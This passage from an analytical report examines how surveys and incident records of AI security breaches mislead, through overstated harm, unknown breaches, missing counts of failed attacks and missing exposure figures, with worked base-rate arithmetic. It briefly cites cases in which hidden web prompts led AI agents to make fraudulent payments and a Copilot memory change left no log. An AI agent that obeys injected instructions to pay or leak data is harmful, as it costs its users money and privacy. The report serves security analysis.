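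It is also unclear which attacks the missing controls would have stopped. Joos (2026), in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports that attackers entered about one in five affected companies through a compromised API, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. Those are mostly ordinary break-ins, which ordinary access management should help prevent. The survey figure therefore can't show whether a read-only login would stop an injected instruction.

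### What incident records leave out

Some records overstate the harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, with entries written partly by AI. Its *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says that the campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses, but Zscaler doesn't report any. Its *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes the Copilot flaw as directly causing harm, although the known attack was Varonis' own demonstration. Counting such entries as losses makes the total too high.

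Other gaps make attacks look rarer than they are. Victims may not notice an attack or may keep it quiet. In IBM's 2025 survey, 8% of organisations, or 48 of 600, didn't know whether their AI systems had been breached. If all of them had been, the number of AI breaches would rise from 78 to 126. If all 48 also had proper controls, the famous 97% would fall to

76 / 126 ≈ 0.60, or 60%

That is an extreme case, but the organisations that don't know are numerous enough to matter.

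A lack of reported exploitation is also weak evidence that none occurred when an attack leaves few traces. Varonis notes that the change to Copilot's memory would leave no log entry that security software would flag. As of July, the flaw in Claude for Chrome was not in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and The Hacker News found no advisory from Anthropic, so a researcher relying on official notices would have missed it.

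Incident records rarely include failed attacks. If four agents had paid the fake licence fee, they could have been four out of five that visited the page or four out of 40,000. The first would suggest that agents badly need tighter payment permissions, and the second that most already resist this attack. Zscaler could examine the page and the wallet, but only the site's owner or the agents' operators could count the visits.

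Incident reports also usually omit the number of systems exposed. Bunq has more than 20 million customers, but that isn't the number who use its assistant. In early 2026 a code fault, with no attacker involved, led Copilot to process emails that companies had marked as protected. The Stack reports that Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January and was still monitoring its fix on 19 February. Fox News reports that Microsoft didn't disclose how many organisations the fault affected.

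Without that number, a comparison of policies can come out backwards. Suppose that agents with broad permissions have 10 recorded incidents and agents with narrow permissions have 30. If there are 1,000 of the first kind and 100,000 of the second, the rates are

broad: 10 / 1,000 = 1%

narrow: 30 / 100,000 = 0.03%

The narrow permissions go with three times as many incidents but about one thirty-third of the rate.
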